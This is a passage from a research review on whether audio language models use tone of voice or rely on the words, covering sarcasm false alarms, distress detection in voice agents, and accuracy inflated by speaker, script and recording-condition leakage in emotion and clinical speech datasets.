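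The voice sometimes mattered more when the words also expressed frustration. With such words, the voice's effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash was 13.6 points larger among the quarter of requests with the greatest vocal contrast than among the quarter with the least. There was no such difference with neutral words. The model may use a mildly frustrated voice mainly to confirm what the words already suggest.

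Gemini 3.1 Pro makes good use of sound in other tasks. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original recordings with their accuracy on synthetic readings of the transcripts. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's identity, the emotion or the setting, Gemini was 27.7 percentage points more accurate with the original recordings, compared with an average gain of 9.8 points for 19 open models. These tests don't deliberately set words against voice, so Gemini may still rely on the words when the two conflict.

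### Hearing distress and acting on it

Live voice systems may detect an emotion without using it in their decisions. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni in simulated phone calls. A crying caller told an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and a sarcastic person agreed to volunteer. Five listeners all recognised the intended emotion in each opening clip.

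In 59 of 60 such calls, the system did what the words suggested and ended the emergency call, approved the transfer or enrolled the volunteer. In the other call, GPT Realtime 2 did not approve a transfer requested in a frightened voice. But when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually detected the emotion. The larger Qwen model was right every time, for both the emotional clips and the calm or sincere ones.

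These systems therefore recognised a strong vocal emotion even when the words contradicted it, which the 2024 and 2025 models rarely did on EMIS. The comparison is only rough, because answering a yes-or-no question that names the emotion is easier than choosing among four emotions. The calls also repeated the same three scenarios and opening clips, so the 60 calls provide much weaker evidence than calls from 60 different people would.

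When told not to act on the words alone, Gemini escalated all five transfers involving a frightened caller and GPT Realtime 2 escalated four, but both still ended every call with the crying caller. Whether a system uses the voice can therefore depend on the decision it has to make, as well as on how clearly it recognises the emotion.

The words also misled these systems about who was speaking. When older voices read lines written for a young child, GPT Realtime 2 always guessed that the speaker was a child. It named speakers' accents correctly in at most 1 of 15 attempts per speaker, usually choosing the country mentioned in the text instead. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani report similar failures for other vocal traits.

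### Has reliance on words weakened?

Newer models are better at recognising some obvious vocal cues, but they show no clear trend towards relying on the voice over emotional words. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.7% on the EMIS clips, below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.1%. In late 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash still depended strongly on frustrated wording. A more informative test would pair strong acted anger with cheerful words, because seven of the eight models Luo, Lu and Salam tested could detect such anger when the words were neutral.

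These models judge the tone of voice by the words, which is the reverse of the acoustic shortcut. In the frustration test, Qwen2.5-Omni responded strongly to the words and hardly at all to a mild change of voice. This makes slight sternness a less likely explanation for its answers in SpeechMentalManip, which suggests that the model may have mistaken stern voices for intimidation. A very harsh synthetic voice could still have influenced it, because it did detect most of the strong acted anger.

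## When models use tone, do they use the right cues?

Audio language models rely mostly on the words when asked about emotion, but their judgements of sarcasm also change with the voice. Using the voice helps only if the models respond to the cues that sarcastic speakers give. The strongest evidence that they often don't comes from Chen and colleagues, who edited the pitch and pauses in sincere clips and found that models then labelled them sarcastic.

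### How much the voice reveals

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much the sound and the words of a single sentence reveal about whether it is sarcastic. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing (X) reduces uncertainty about another (Y):

MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the label and X is either the sound or the transcript. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. A yes-or-no label has 1 bit of uncertainty when both answers are equally likely. To estimate H(Y | X), the researchers trained classifiers on 690 clips from television comedies, using speech encoders for the sound and the language model GPT-2 for the transcripts.

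The sound provided about 0.22 bits of information about sarcasm and the words about 0.02, equivalent to yes-or-no answers that are right 77% and 58% of the time. In podcast speech labelled with ten emotions, the sound also provided more than ten times as much information as the words, a difference of 0.46 bits. The sound provided only 2.4 times as much information as the words for recognising questions, which English also marks by word order.

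The tenfold ratio probably exaggerates the importance of the voice. A recording contains the words too, so this method counts anything GPT-2 missed in the transcript as information from the voice. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and stronger text models do better. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, trained Llama 3 on transcripts of Mandarin stand-up comedy and reached an F1 score of 70.9 out of 100, compared with 78.6 for an audio language model trained on the same task. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that earlier lines of dialogue would make the words more informative, and that their estimate for prosody may include laughter. Even so, the voice clearly contains information that can help a model.

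### What adding audio changed

Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni whether the speaker was being sarcastic in each of 1,202 English clips from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin clips from televised stand-up comedy. About half the clips in each language were sarcastic. The researchers first used software to reduce audience laughter and background noise. Neither model had extra training for the task.

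The models received each clip in five forms: the transcript, the speech, the speech filtered to remove most of the words, the transcript with the speech, and the transcript with the filtered speech. Qwen3-Omni almost never labeled a clip "sarcastic" when it received only the filtered speech.

When the researchers added full speech to the transcript, Qwen3-Omni's false alarms in English rose by 9.8 percentage points as a share of all clips. Half the clips were sincere, so the model wrongly flagged about another fifth of the sincere clips. Filtered speech raised false alarms by 12.0 points. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6 points with full speech and 7.6 with filtered speech.

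The paper's abstract states that audio had this effect "without improving true positive detection", but the results contradict this. With full speech, the rate of missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 points in English and 9.7 in Mandarin, which means the model detected more of the sarcastic clips. The two changes nearly cancel out, so overall accuracy fell by about 2.3 points in English and rose by about 1.1 in Mandarin. Audio made Qwen3-Omni more likely to answer "sarcastic" but hardly better at distinguishing sarcastic clips from the rest.

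Chen and colleagues also report that adding speech raised the average F1 score for both models in both languages. The English gain is doubtful, because their average gives two sets of about 180 clips as much weight as the main set of 841. On the main set, adding speech lowered F1 from 67.2 to 65.5 for Qwen3-Omni and from 63.2 to 60.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The Mandarin gain is more convincing, because both models also improved on the largest Mandarin set.

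Li, Gao and colleagues also found that adding audio to the transcript corrected some errors and caused others when they tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the same two collections. On 406 Mandarin clips, the audio corrected 34 misses but caused 43 new false alarms. On 181 English clips, it corrected 24 errors and introduced 13. Neither overall change in accuracy was statistically significant, and the two teams share a member.

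Audio can also change a model's answers without providing any useful information. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* used recordings of people reading neutral sentences during an experiment in which they held a hand in cold or warm water. When the speaker had reported little or no pain, OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85.0% of the recordings, compared with 6.3% of the transcripts. Its accuracy on the recordings, averaged over the "pain" and "no pain" classes, was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Most of the other models made the opposite mistake and almost always answered "no pain".

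### Real sarcasm and false alarms

To find out what caused the false alarms, Chen and colleagues took 66 acoustic measurements of each clip. They compared sincere clips that a model judged correctly from the transcript but called sarcastic when given either version of the audio with sincere clips that the model judged correctly with audio. Separately, they measured how sarcastic clips differed from sincere ones.

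The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Property | How sarcastic clips differed from sincere ones | How false alarms differed from correctly judged sincere clips |
|---|---|---|
| English pitch | Lower median (−0.40) | Higher maximum (+0.27) |
| English loudness | Higher peak (+0.47) | No clear difference |
| English timing | Longer clips (+0.32) | More frequent pauses (+0.22) |
| Mandarin pitch | More peaks (+0.74) | Higher average (+0.38) |
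| Mandarin pauses | More total pause time (+0.80) | More uneven pauses (+0.36) |

In English, the sincere speech that models mistook for sarcasm was higher in pitch, while genuine sarcasm was lower. In Mandarin, pitch and pauses mattered in both comparisons, but in different ways. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a stereotype of expressive speech rather than to how sarcasm actually sounds.

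The measurements alone only weakly support this conclusion, especially in English. Four of the 66 measures clearly separated false alarms from the other sincere clips, but at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about three would do so by chance if the two groups were no different.

The cues to real sarcasm may also come partly from how the clips were cut. A longer clip has more room for pauses and pitch peaks, so several of the Mandarin cues could reflect length. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sarcastic clips in an earlier version of the English collection averaged 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.5 for sincere ones. Sarcastic remarks may take longer to say, but the people who cut the clips may also have kept more of the speech around them.

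Finally, actors and comedians may signal sarcasm more clearly than people do in conversation. The sound-only detector in *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 score of 75.3 on the English television clips but 62.9 on spontaneous podcast speech. Differences in recording or labelling could explain some of this gap, but cues measured on television are not a safe standard for everyday sarcasm.

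### Raising the pitch and lengthening the pauses

Chen and colleagues then tested the suspected cues directly. They took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly and raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones). They also made existing pauses 49% longer in English and the longest pauses 27% longer in Mandarin. They based the size of these changes on the false alarms they had measured, so the edited clips were not unusually high or halting.

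After the edit, the models called 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips sarcastic, depending on the model and whether the speech was filtered. The reverse edit corrected 30% to 56% of false alarms. Neither edit changed the words, so the sound must have changed the answers.

Pitch and pauses may not have caused all of the changes. The researchers don't report running the clips through the same software without editing them as a control, and an automated rating of sound quality fell by 0.30 points in English and 0.17 in Mandarin.

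This control is particularly important because of how the clips were chosen. The models had judged all the sincere clips correctly before the edit, so any disturbance that made their answers less consistent could only add errors. The reverse edit used clips the models had got wrong, so a disturbance could only correct errors. Some of the flips in both directions may therefore be unrelated to the intended cues.

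The reporting also has some inconsistencies. The paper lists 95 edited English clips, but its highest flip rate, 60.53%, does not correspond to a whole number of clips out of 95. For the reverse edit on speech without a transcript, both models have identical correction rates, 56.3% in English and 53.9% in Mandarin, which could be a copying error. The effects are too large for these problems to overturn, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

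Chen and colleagues also tried the edit on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, where it flipped 5% to 17% of the clips, far fewer than with the Qwen models. They then designed another edit based on Gemini's false alarms, which had higher pitch in English but a simpler melody and slower timing. On English speech without a transcript, this edit flipped 21 percentage points more clips than the original one. The two edits were made in much the same way, so they should have had similar effects if software damage were the only cause, unless the new one did more damage. The comparison suggests that the edited properties mattered and that different models respond to somewhat different cues.

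Not every flip is clearly a mistake, either. More pause time was the strongest sign of sarcasm in the Mandarin collection, so lengthening the pauses made those clips more like real sarcasm in one respect. In English, sarcastic clips tended to be longer, and lengthening the pauses also lengthens the clip. Only raising the pitch of the English clips clearly goes against the pattern of real sarcasm. The researchers don't report how people heard the edited clips, so it's unclear how many of the new answers a human listener would share.

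A better test would have both models and listeners judge three versions of each recording: one with only the pitch edited, one with only the pauses edited, and one unedited. If raising the pitch alone made the models answer "sarcastic" much more often but did not change listeners' judgments, that would be strong evidence of an acoustic shortcut.

### A contrast between words and tone

Qwen3-Omni almost never called filtered speech sarcastic when it heard the speech alone, but it produced many false alarms when the same speech came with a transcript. This suggests that the model was not simply flagging any high-pitched speech as sarcastic, since it would not need the words to do that. Chen and colleagues argue that the transcript gives the model a literal meaning to compare with the tone, and that the model then mistakes an ordinary lively delivery for a contradiction.

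In one sincere clip, a character says "You had no relationship!!" In its reasoning before answering, Qwen3-Omni described the voice as high-pitched and drawn out, treated the words as a serious statement, and concluded that the two clashed. With filtered speech, it described a "playful exaggeration" and reached the same conclusion. This mistake differs from calling every loud dialogue a threat, because the model seems to consider what the words mean but misjudge how the tone relates to that meaning.

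The written reasoning is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not name the cue that changed its answer. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge speech quality. Raising the volume changed the models' preferences, but one model's explanations never mentioned loudness. The other models' explanations also rarely named the property that the researchers had changed, and used general terms such as "naturalness" instead.

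Chen and colleagues go further and claim that neither the transcript nor the audio alone triggers the false alarms. This is too strong, because their edit also flipped some of Gemini's answers when Gemini received speech without a transcript. Gemini could still have recognised the words from the audio, so it may need access to the words, but it doesn't always need a transcript.

Adding a transcript to the speech also has inconsistent effects. Chen and colleagues found that it increased false alarms for both Qwen models. When Li, Gao and colleagues added one for Qwen2.5-Omni, false alarms fell from 149 to 140 among 219 sincere Mandarin clips and fell slightly in English. Chen and colleagues cleaned the audio first, which may explain the difference. They report that cleaning alone reduced false alarms on speech without a transcript, which left more room for an increase when they added one.

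### Reacting to the voice without recognising sarcasm

Sun and colleagues looked at both Qwen3-Omni's final answer and its confidence that a clip was sarcastic. They used 690 clips from English sitcoms and 3,960 from Mandarin conversations, without transcripts. For each clip, they made one version that kept the words but flattened the pitch and loudness, another that kept the melody but made the words hard to understand, and a third with both changes. The flattening was only partial in Mandarin, where pitch helps distinguish words.

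The table shows how often the model gave a higher sarcasm score to a randomly chosen sarcastic clip than to a randomly chosen sincere one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 78% | 73% |
| Words kept, delivery flattened | 67% | 69% |
| Melody kept, words obscured | 37% | 55% |
| Both changes | 34% | 47% |

The model recognised sarcasm much better from the words than from the melody. Clip length partly explains the very low English scores, because the model gave lower scores to longer unintelligible clips and the sarcastic clips were longer. After Sun and colleagues adjusted for length, the words still had a 14-point advantage over the melody in English and a 15-point advantage in Mandarin.

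The model did respond to melody. When the words were obscured, it gave clips a higher sarcasm score with their melody than without it in 83% of cases in English and 75% in Mandarin. But the increase was nearly as large for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones. Choosing the clip with the larger increase in a pair would identify the sarcastic one only 52% of the time in English and 57% in Mandarin. The score never rose enough for the model to answer "sarcastic".

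These results support the idea that a lively voice can make a model more likely to judge a speaker sarcastic, whether or not the speaker is. They also show that testing for a change in score is not enough, because a model can respond to the voice without getting useful information from it.

Qwen3-Omni may use some genuine vocal cues to sarcasm when the words are clear, at least in English, though expressive speech also misleads it. It scored 11 points higher on the original clips than on the flattened versions, and 9 points higher when the researchers compared only clips from the same speaker. Part of this gain could come from clearer words, since flattening made the speech harder to transcribe. But the model scored only 69% on a clear synthetic reading of the transcripts, so the original voices probably added information. In Mandarin, the gain almost disappeared when the researchers compared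 clips from the same conversation.

### Do listeners use the same cues?

Li, Nayak and Coler used synthetic clips of neutral sentences in which speed, loudness and the liveliness of the pitch varied separately. They gave 66 listeners no context and asked them to rate how sarcastic the clips sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-Omni rated the same clips six times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

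| Change in the voice | Effect on listeners' ratings | Effect on Qwen3-Omni's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Slow instead of fast | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Flat pitch instead of lively | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Loud instead of soft | +0.29 | +0.04 |

Listeners relied mainly on loudness and the model mainly on slowness. These were the only statistically significant effects in the table. The model's ranking of the clips was unrelated to the listeners', with a correlation of −0.11 that could easily have arisen by chance.

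The model could probably detect loudness, even though it gave it little weight. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Qwen3-Omni identified the louder of two clips 95% of the time when the difference was exaggerated. Li, Nayak and Coler also told the model to consider loudness, along with speed and pitch. The model seems to have treated loudness as less relevant to sarcasm, although the differences in their clips may have been harder to detect.

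The listeners aren't a perfect standard either. Even loudness changed their ratings by less than a third of a point, and individual listeners agreed very little with one another, although their average ratings were stable. Many were not native speakers of English. Without context, they may have rated how unusual a voice sounded rather than whether the speaker meant the opposite of the words.

Slowness is also a reasonable cue. Chen and colleagues describe slower speech as one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages, so the model's choice fits how people often speak, though it doesn't match the cues these listeners used. The experiment doesn't test whether high pitch misleads the model, because it varied how much the pitch moved, not how high it was. Its result on speed may, however, be related to the finding about pauses. Li, Nayak and Coler measured speed by clip length,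 so some of their slow clips may also have had longer pauses.

Models can agree with listeners and still use the wrong cue. Huo and colleagues played pairs of clips to five models that judge speech quality and asked which was better. When the clips differed only by 6 decibels of volume, the models chose the louder one 58% of the time on average, counting a tie as half, and people chose it 61% of the time. Turning up the volume doesn't make the speaker clearer or more natural, so people and models share this bias. They differed on happy speech, which the models chose over a neutral reading 53% of the time and people only 41%.

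## How much accuracy comes from speakers, scripts and recording conditions?

If a classifier's test clips share speakers, lines or microphones with its training clips, its score may be higher than it would be on new recordings. Familiar speakers are the best-documented problem for emotion classifiers. In an audit from October 2026, accuracy fell by 7 to 63 percentage points when the test speakers were kept out of the training data. Repeated lines can also inflate scores, especially for models that read the words. The most extreme result involved recording conditions, with near-perfect accuracy from silence, but it came from medical recordings. Nobody appears to have published the same test on emotion or persuasion data.

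### Familiar speakers

*Beyond Accuracy* audits seven emotion classifiers from five published papers. The researchers trained and tested each classifier twice on each of three collections of acted speech. They first split the recordings at random, so the test data included speakers from the training data, and then tested only on new speakers. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower with new speakers in all 21 comparisons.

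The table shows five of the classifiers. The other two are variants of the convolutional network and lost almost as much accuracy. Each cell gives the accuracy with shared speakers and then with new ones. Random guessing would give 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other collections.

| Classifier | Trained on altered copies of clips | RAVDESS (24 speakers) | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | SAVEE (4 speakers) |
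|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder | No | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
| Vision transformer | No | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |

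The convolutional network lost the most accuracy on SAVEE, falling from 88.1% with familiar speakers to 25.0% with unfamiliar ones. The classifier built on wav2vec 2.0 lost the least, dropping 6.9 points on EMO-DB. The vision transformer lost only 8.3 points on EMO-DB, but its accuracy with familiar speakers was already low, at 61.7%.

### What a model learns from a familiar voice

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that most published performance on acted collections comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. This can't be quite right, because the same actors record every emotion in these collections, so a model that could identify only the actor would still have to guess the emotion. However, a model can learn how a familiar actor expresses each emotion.

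Suppose Anna's voice averages 200 hertz when she is calm and 260 when she is angry, while Beth's averages 260 when she is calm. A model trained on both women can learn that 260 hertz means anger from Anna and calm from Beth. These rules do capture emotion in the two women, but they are of little use with other people, because 260 hertz from a stranger could mean either anger or calm.

One published result in the audit supports this explanation. In the paper that introduced it, the wav2vec 2.0 classifier reached 75.7% accuracy on new speakers from RAVDESS, and 84.3% when the features were adjusted for each speaker using statistics from that speaker's own recordings. This adjustment requires no emotion labels from the test speakers, only enough speech to establish what is normal for each voice. It counts as a leak in the audit, but it would be fair for a device that hears the same person every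 day.

When each speaker has only one label, a model can get the label right by recognizing the speaker. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, using interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. When they replaced 714 of the 5,117 training clips with other speech from the test speakers, a wav2vec 2.0 classifier's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 97.7%, even though the test clips and the amount of training data stayed the same. The model could also identify the right speaker out of 38 for 91% of the clips.

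About 70% of the people interviewed were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would probably have done better than 58.7%. In this case, most of the apparent skill seems to have come from recognising people. That explanation doesn't work for actors who perform every emotion.

### Altered copies and too few voices

Familiar voices explain only part of the losses in the audit. Four of the seven classifiers used augmentation, which adds altered copies of the clips to the training data, such as copies with background noise or a different pitch or speed. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the original researchers made these copies before splitting the data. A test clip could therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set, so the model only had to recognise the clip. When the auditors tested the classifiers on new speakers, they also altered only the training clips,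 so this condition removed both the near-duplicates and the familiar voices.

The four classifiers with augmentation lost 46 points on average, and the three without it lost 18. On each of the three collections, every classifier with augmentation lost more than every classifier without it. The designs differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the augmented copies caused the larger losses. But the classifiers without them give a cleaner estimate of the effect of familiar speakers.

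The auditors also tested EmoFormer on a collection called EARS, where its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Because EARS has 107 speakers, they argue that the problem is not confined to small collections. But they used 749 clips, seven per speaker, covering seven emotions. If each speaker recorded each emotion once, the model had no other recording from which to learn how a test speaker sounds when angry. Hearing the speaker's other emotions may have helped, but most of the extra accuracy more likely came from altered copies of the test clips.

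SAVEE has a different problem. It has only four speakers, and the auditors set aside one for testing and one for choosing when to stop training. That leaves two speakers for training (the paper's text says three), whereas a random split trains on all four. A model trained on only two people may treat their habits as general signs of anger. Some of the drop in accuracy on SAVEE therefore comes from the lack of variety in the training data, and adding speakers might reduce it.

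Results on IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations, suggest a smaller effect. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) gathered published scores for it in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*. Four methods had been tested with both kinds of split, and they were 6.5 to 6.9 points more accurate with random splits than with new speakers. The comparison is rough, because some papers divided the data into five parts for one score and ten for the other. Three of the four methods used the pretrained encoders HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. For classifiers with a pretrained encoder, a loss of roughly 7 to 26 points therefore seems more typical than the audit's maximum of 63.

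The auditors suggest that pretraining may have removed the speaker's characteristics from wav2vec 2.0's vectors. But Yeh and colleagues found that a model with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder identified the speaker 96% of the time, which is evidence against this. A better explanation may be that the encoder had learned to represent speech from 960 hours of recordings, so the emotion classifier didn't have to learn this from a few actors. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

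### Repeated lines

The ten actors in IEMOCAP worked in five pairs, and different pairs performed the same scripts as well as improvising. Researchers usually hold out one pair for testing, but the other four may have spoken the same lines. A text model can then label a test line "angry" because that line was angry in training, without using its meaning. A high score from transcripts can also come from what the words mean, so researchers have to hold out the scripts too to find out whether it comes from memorization.

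Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features*, compared splitting the IEMOCAP clips at random, by speaker, and by both speaker and script. They trained text classifiers on the transcripts and an audio classifier on measurements such as pitch, loudness and voice quality.

Random splits inflated the scores of both the audio and text classifiers. Holding out speakers corrected the audio classifier's score, which hardly changed when the researchers also held out the script. The text classifiers' scores remained much too high until the researchers held out both. A split that holds out only speakers can therefore test an audio model fairly but still inflate a text model's score, which biases a comparison between them in favour of text.

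The strictest split also left less training data and used only one script for testing. The smaller training set probably didn't cause the text classifiers' lower scores, because it barely affected the audio classifier. But the experiment can't rule out that the test script was unusually hard to judge from its words.

With the strict split, the best text classifier recognised an average of 55.2% of the clips of each emotion, and the audio classifier 56.0%. Guessing would give 25%. Earlier studies had found a large advantage for text on IEMOCAP, and Pepino and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the repeated scripts. Combining text and audio raised the average to about 65%. On the spontaneous speech of MSP-Podcast, text did better than audio, with 51.0% against 45.7%. Repeated scripts probably don't explain that gap, but the audio classifier had no pretrained encoder and was weak by current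 standards.

The split also affected which text model looked best. A larger version overfitted the training dialogues, but the researchers could see this only when they held out both speakers and scripts. Choosing a model by its score on a more lenient split could have meant picking the one that had memorised more.

### Recognising a sentence by its sound

If a sentence usually comes with one emotion in the training data, a classifier can learn to associate the sound of that sentence with the emotion, even without a transcript. This doesn't help when people say something else. *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition* (2022) reports that emotion recognition got worse when the test sentences were absent from training, and argues that researchers should split their data by script as well as by speaker. Citing earlier research, Dietrich (2026)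 reports in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* that accuracy is typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower on new sentences than on new speakers.

The wording of the fixed sentences in EMO-DB and RAVDESS doesn't reveal the emotion, but a model can still learn how a particular sentence sounds when spoken sadly without learning how sadness sounds in general. Dietrich raises this concern after listening to EMO-DB, where he heard longer pauses in sad speech and a staccato rhythm in angry speech. These pauses and rhythms could also be signs of emotion, since they occurred across speakers.

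All the actors in EMO-DB speak the same ten sentences, so the usual split by speaker doesn't test a model on new text. Dietrich's claim that nobody can run such a test with EMO-DB is too strong, because researchers could train on eight of the sentences and test on the other two. However, ten sentences are too few for a precise result.

### Easier scripts for a different reason

Scripted speech can be easier to classify even when the words don't indicate the emotion. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of 200 actors, who spoke three fixed sentences in five emotions and also improvised scenes. The fixed sentences suit any emotion. For example, one is a question about whether the listener knows that tomorrow is a public holiday.

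The researchers trained an acoustic classifier to distinguish four of the emotions and always tested it on new speakers. It scored 74.0% with scripted speech, 61.8% with improvised speech and 67.3% with both. The classifier can't have done better with scripted speech by memorizing which lines go with which emotion, because each sentence occurs in every emotion.

Wongpithayadisai and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may have led to more consistent labels, but their figures don't support this well. In the clips they kept for training, listeners agreed slightly less about scripted speech than about improvised speech (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.680 and 0.697). Strong acting may be a better explanation. The actors performed half of the scripted clips at high intensity, and listeners recognised the intended emotion in 88% of those that remained after filtering, compared with 69% at low intensity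 and 75% for improvised speech. Fixed sentences also left the classifier with less variation to handle, since it never had to separate an emotion's effect on the voice from the effect of unfamiliar words.

The 74.0% doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a fourth sentence. A test on another collection suggests that it had learned something narrower. When the researchers tested their Thai models on German speech from EMO-DB, the one trained on improvised speech scored 50.8% and the one trained on scripts scored 41.6%, but the two were about equal on Italian speech.

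### A diagnosis from silence

A recording also contains background noise and the effects of the room and microphone. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, showed how much these can contribute to accuracy. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The researchers used the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture.

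A wav2vec 2.0 classifier was trained to identify the diagnosis from recordings with all the speech removed and the remaining silences joined together. It was right 98.9% of the time. Joining the silences prevented the model from using the length of individual pauses, which might be a real symptom, and no participant was in both the training and test data, so the recordings of patients must have differed from those of healthy people in some other way.

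The researchers also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, from which it correctly identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. They then reduced the steady background noise, equalised the volume and trained the classifiers again.

| Part of the recording | Original accuracy | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recording | 97.2% | 82.0% |
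| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |

Accuracy on cleaned silence is about what a model would get without any useful information. Of the 267 participants, 168 had probable or possible Alzheimer's, so always giving that diagnosis would be right about 63% of the time. Cleaning doesn't seem to have damaged the speech much, because the same treatment left accuracy on complete recordings from a Mandarin collection almost unchanged, at 80.7% compared with 81.0%. The silences in the Mandarin collection were never informative, and accuracy on them was 57.3%. Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other recording factors in the Pitt corpus but don't identify the exact cause.

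### Five more medical collections

In September 2026, *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) extended the test to five more clinical collections, always testing models on speakers who were not in the training data. Two of the collections cover Parkinson's disease, one covers depression, and one covers dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by a neurological disorder). The fifth, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the researchers trained models to identify where each recording was made instead of a diagnosis.

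The table shows their results with wav2vec 2.0 vectors. The scores are F1 scores weighted by class size, and 1 is perfect.

| Collection and task | Full recording | Non-speech only | Full, denoised | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
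| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

In three of the five collections, the parts without speech were at least as informative as the full recordings. The result for UCLASS is the clearest, because a room or a microphone can identify a recording site. It confirms that non-speech audio contains information about recording conditions, but it isn't evidence about diagnosing stuttering.

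The diagnostic results are less certain. About three-quarters of the people in the depression collection were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66, not far below 0.74. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and about three of them would be in the test data. Jouaiti and Ma used software to find the parts without speech, and it may have missed some weak or slurred speech, so the "silence" in TORGO could contain real symptoms. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this risk in the Pitt corpus by using the timestamps in manual transcripts.

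Removing noise had mixed effects. It reduced the score for non-speech from 0.90 to 0.71 on TORGO and from 0.89 to 0.66 on UCLASS, as expected if the classifiers had been using background noise. But when the researchers replaced wav2vec 2.0 with a set of 6,373 acoustic measurements, removing noise raised the score for non-speech on MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87. This collection has only 37 participants, so a few changed answers could explain the increase. Another classifier still scored 0.92 on the parts of TORGO without speech after the researchers equalised the volume.

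Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't identified the cues or shown that all the accuracy comes from them. Their results give good reason to distrust scores from these collections but don't show that speech is useless for diagnosis.

### Could silence reveal an emotion?

These are all medical tasks, so their results may not carry over to emotion. A patient has the same diagnosis throughout a session, so any difference between the rooms or equipment used for patients and healthy people can reveal the label. An actor usually performs every emotion in one session, so recognising the room helps a model no more than recognising the actor. The risk is greater for podcasts, films and debates, where angry and calm clips may come from different programmes. In the debating tournaments that Nguyen and colleagues studied, for example, recording quality differed between competitions. A test on silence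 could show whether those differences helped to predict the judges' scores.

Even in recordings from a single studio, background hiss could give a model a clue to the emotion. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues set every clip to the same average volume after recording. If a sad clip was originally 10 decibels quieter than an angry one, this step makes its hiss 10 decibels louder relative to the hiss in the angry clip. A model might then use the hiss to estimate how loudly the actor had spoken. Equalising the volume therefore doesn't necessarily remove information about loudness, though nobody has shown that models used hiss this way in the Thai corpus.

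The closest evidence on emotion comes from the Thai researchers, who tested their studio-trained models on sessions recorded over Zoom. Accuracy on four emotions fell from 67.3% to 56.1%. The speakers were new in both tests, so familiar voices can't explain the drop, but the sound quality, rooms and performances all differed. The result shows that a model may work less well outside the studio, but not that the studio recordings gave away the emotions.

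Silence can also be a legitimate cue to emotion. *The Effect of Silence Feature in Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition* (2020) uses silence as an input to an emotion model and notes that the length of pauses affects which emotion listeners perceive. A test for recording artefacts should therefore remove the timing of the pauses and keep only the sound within them, as the study of the Pitt corpus did.

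### Safeguards for speakers

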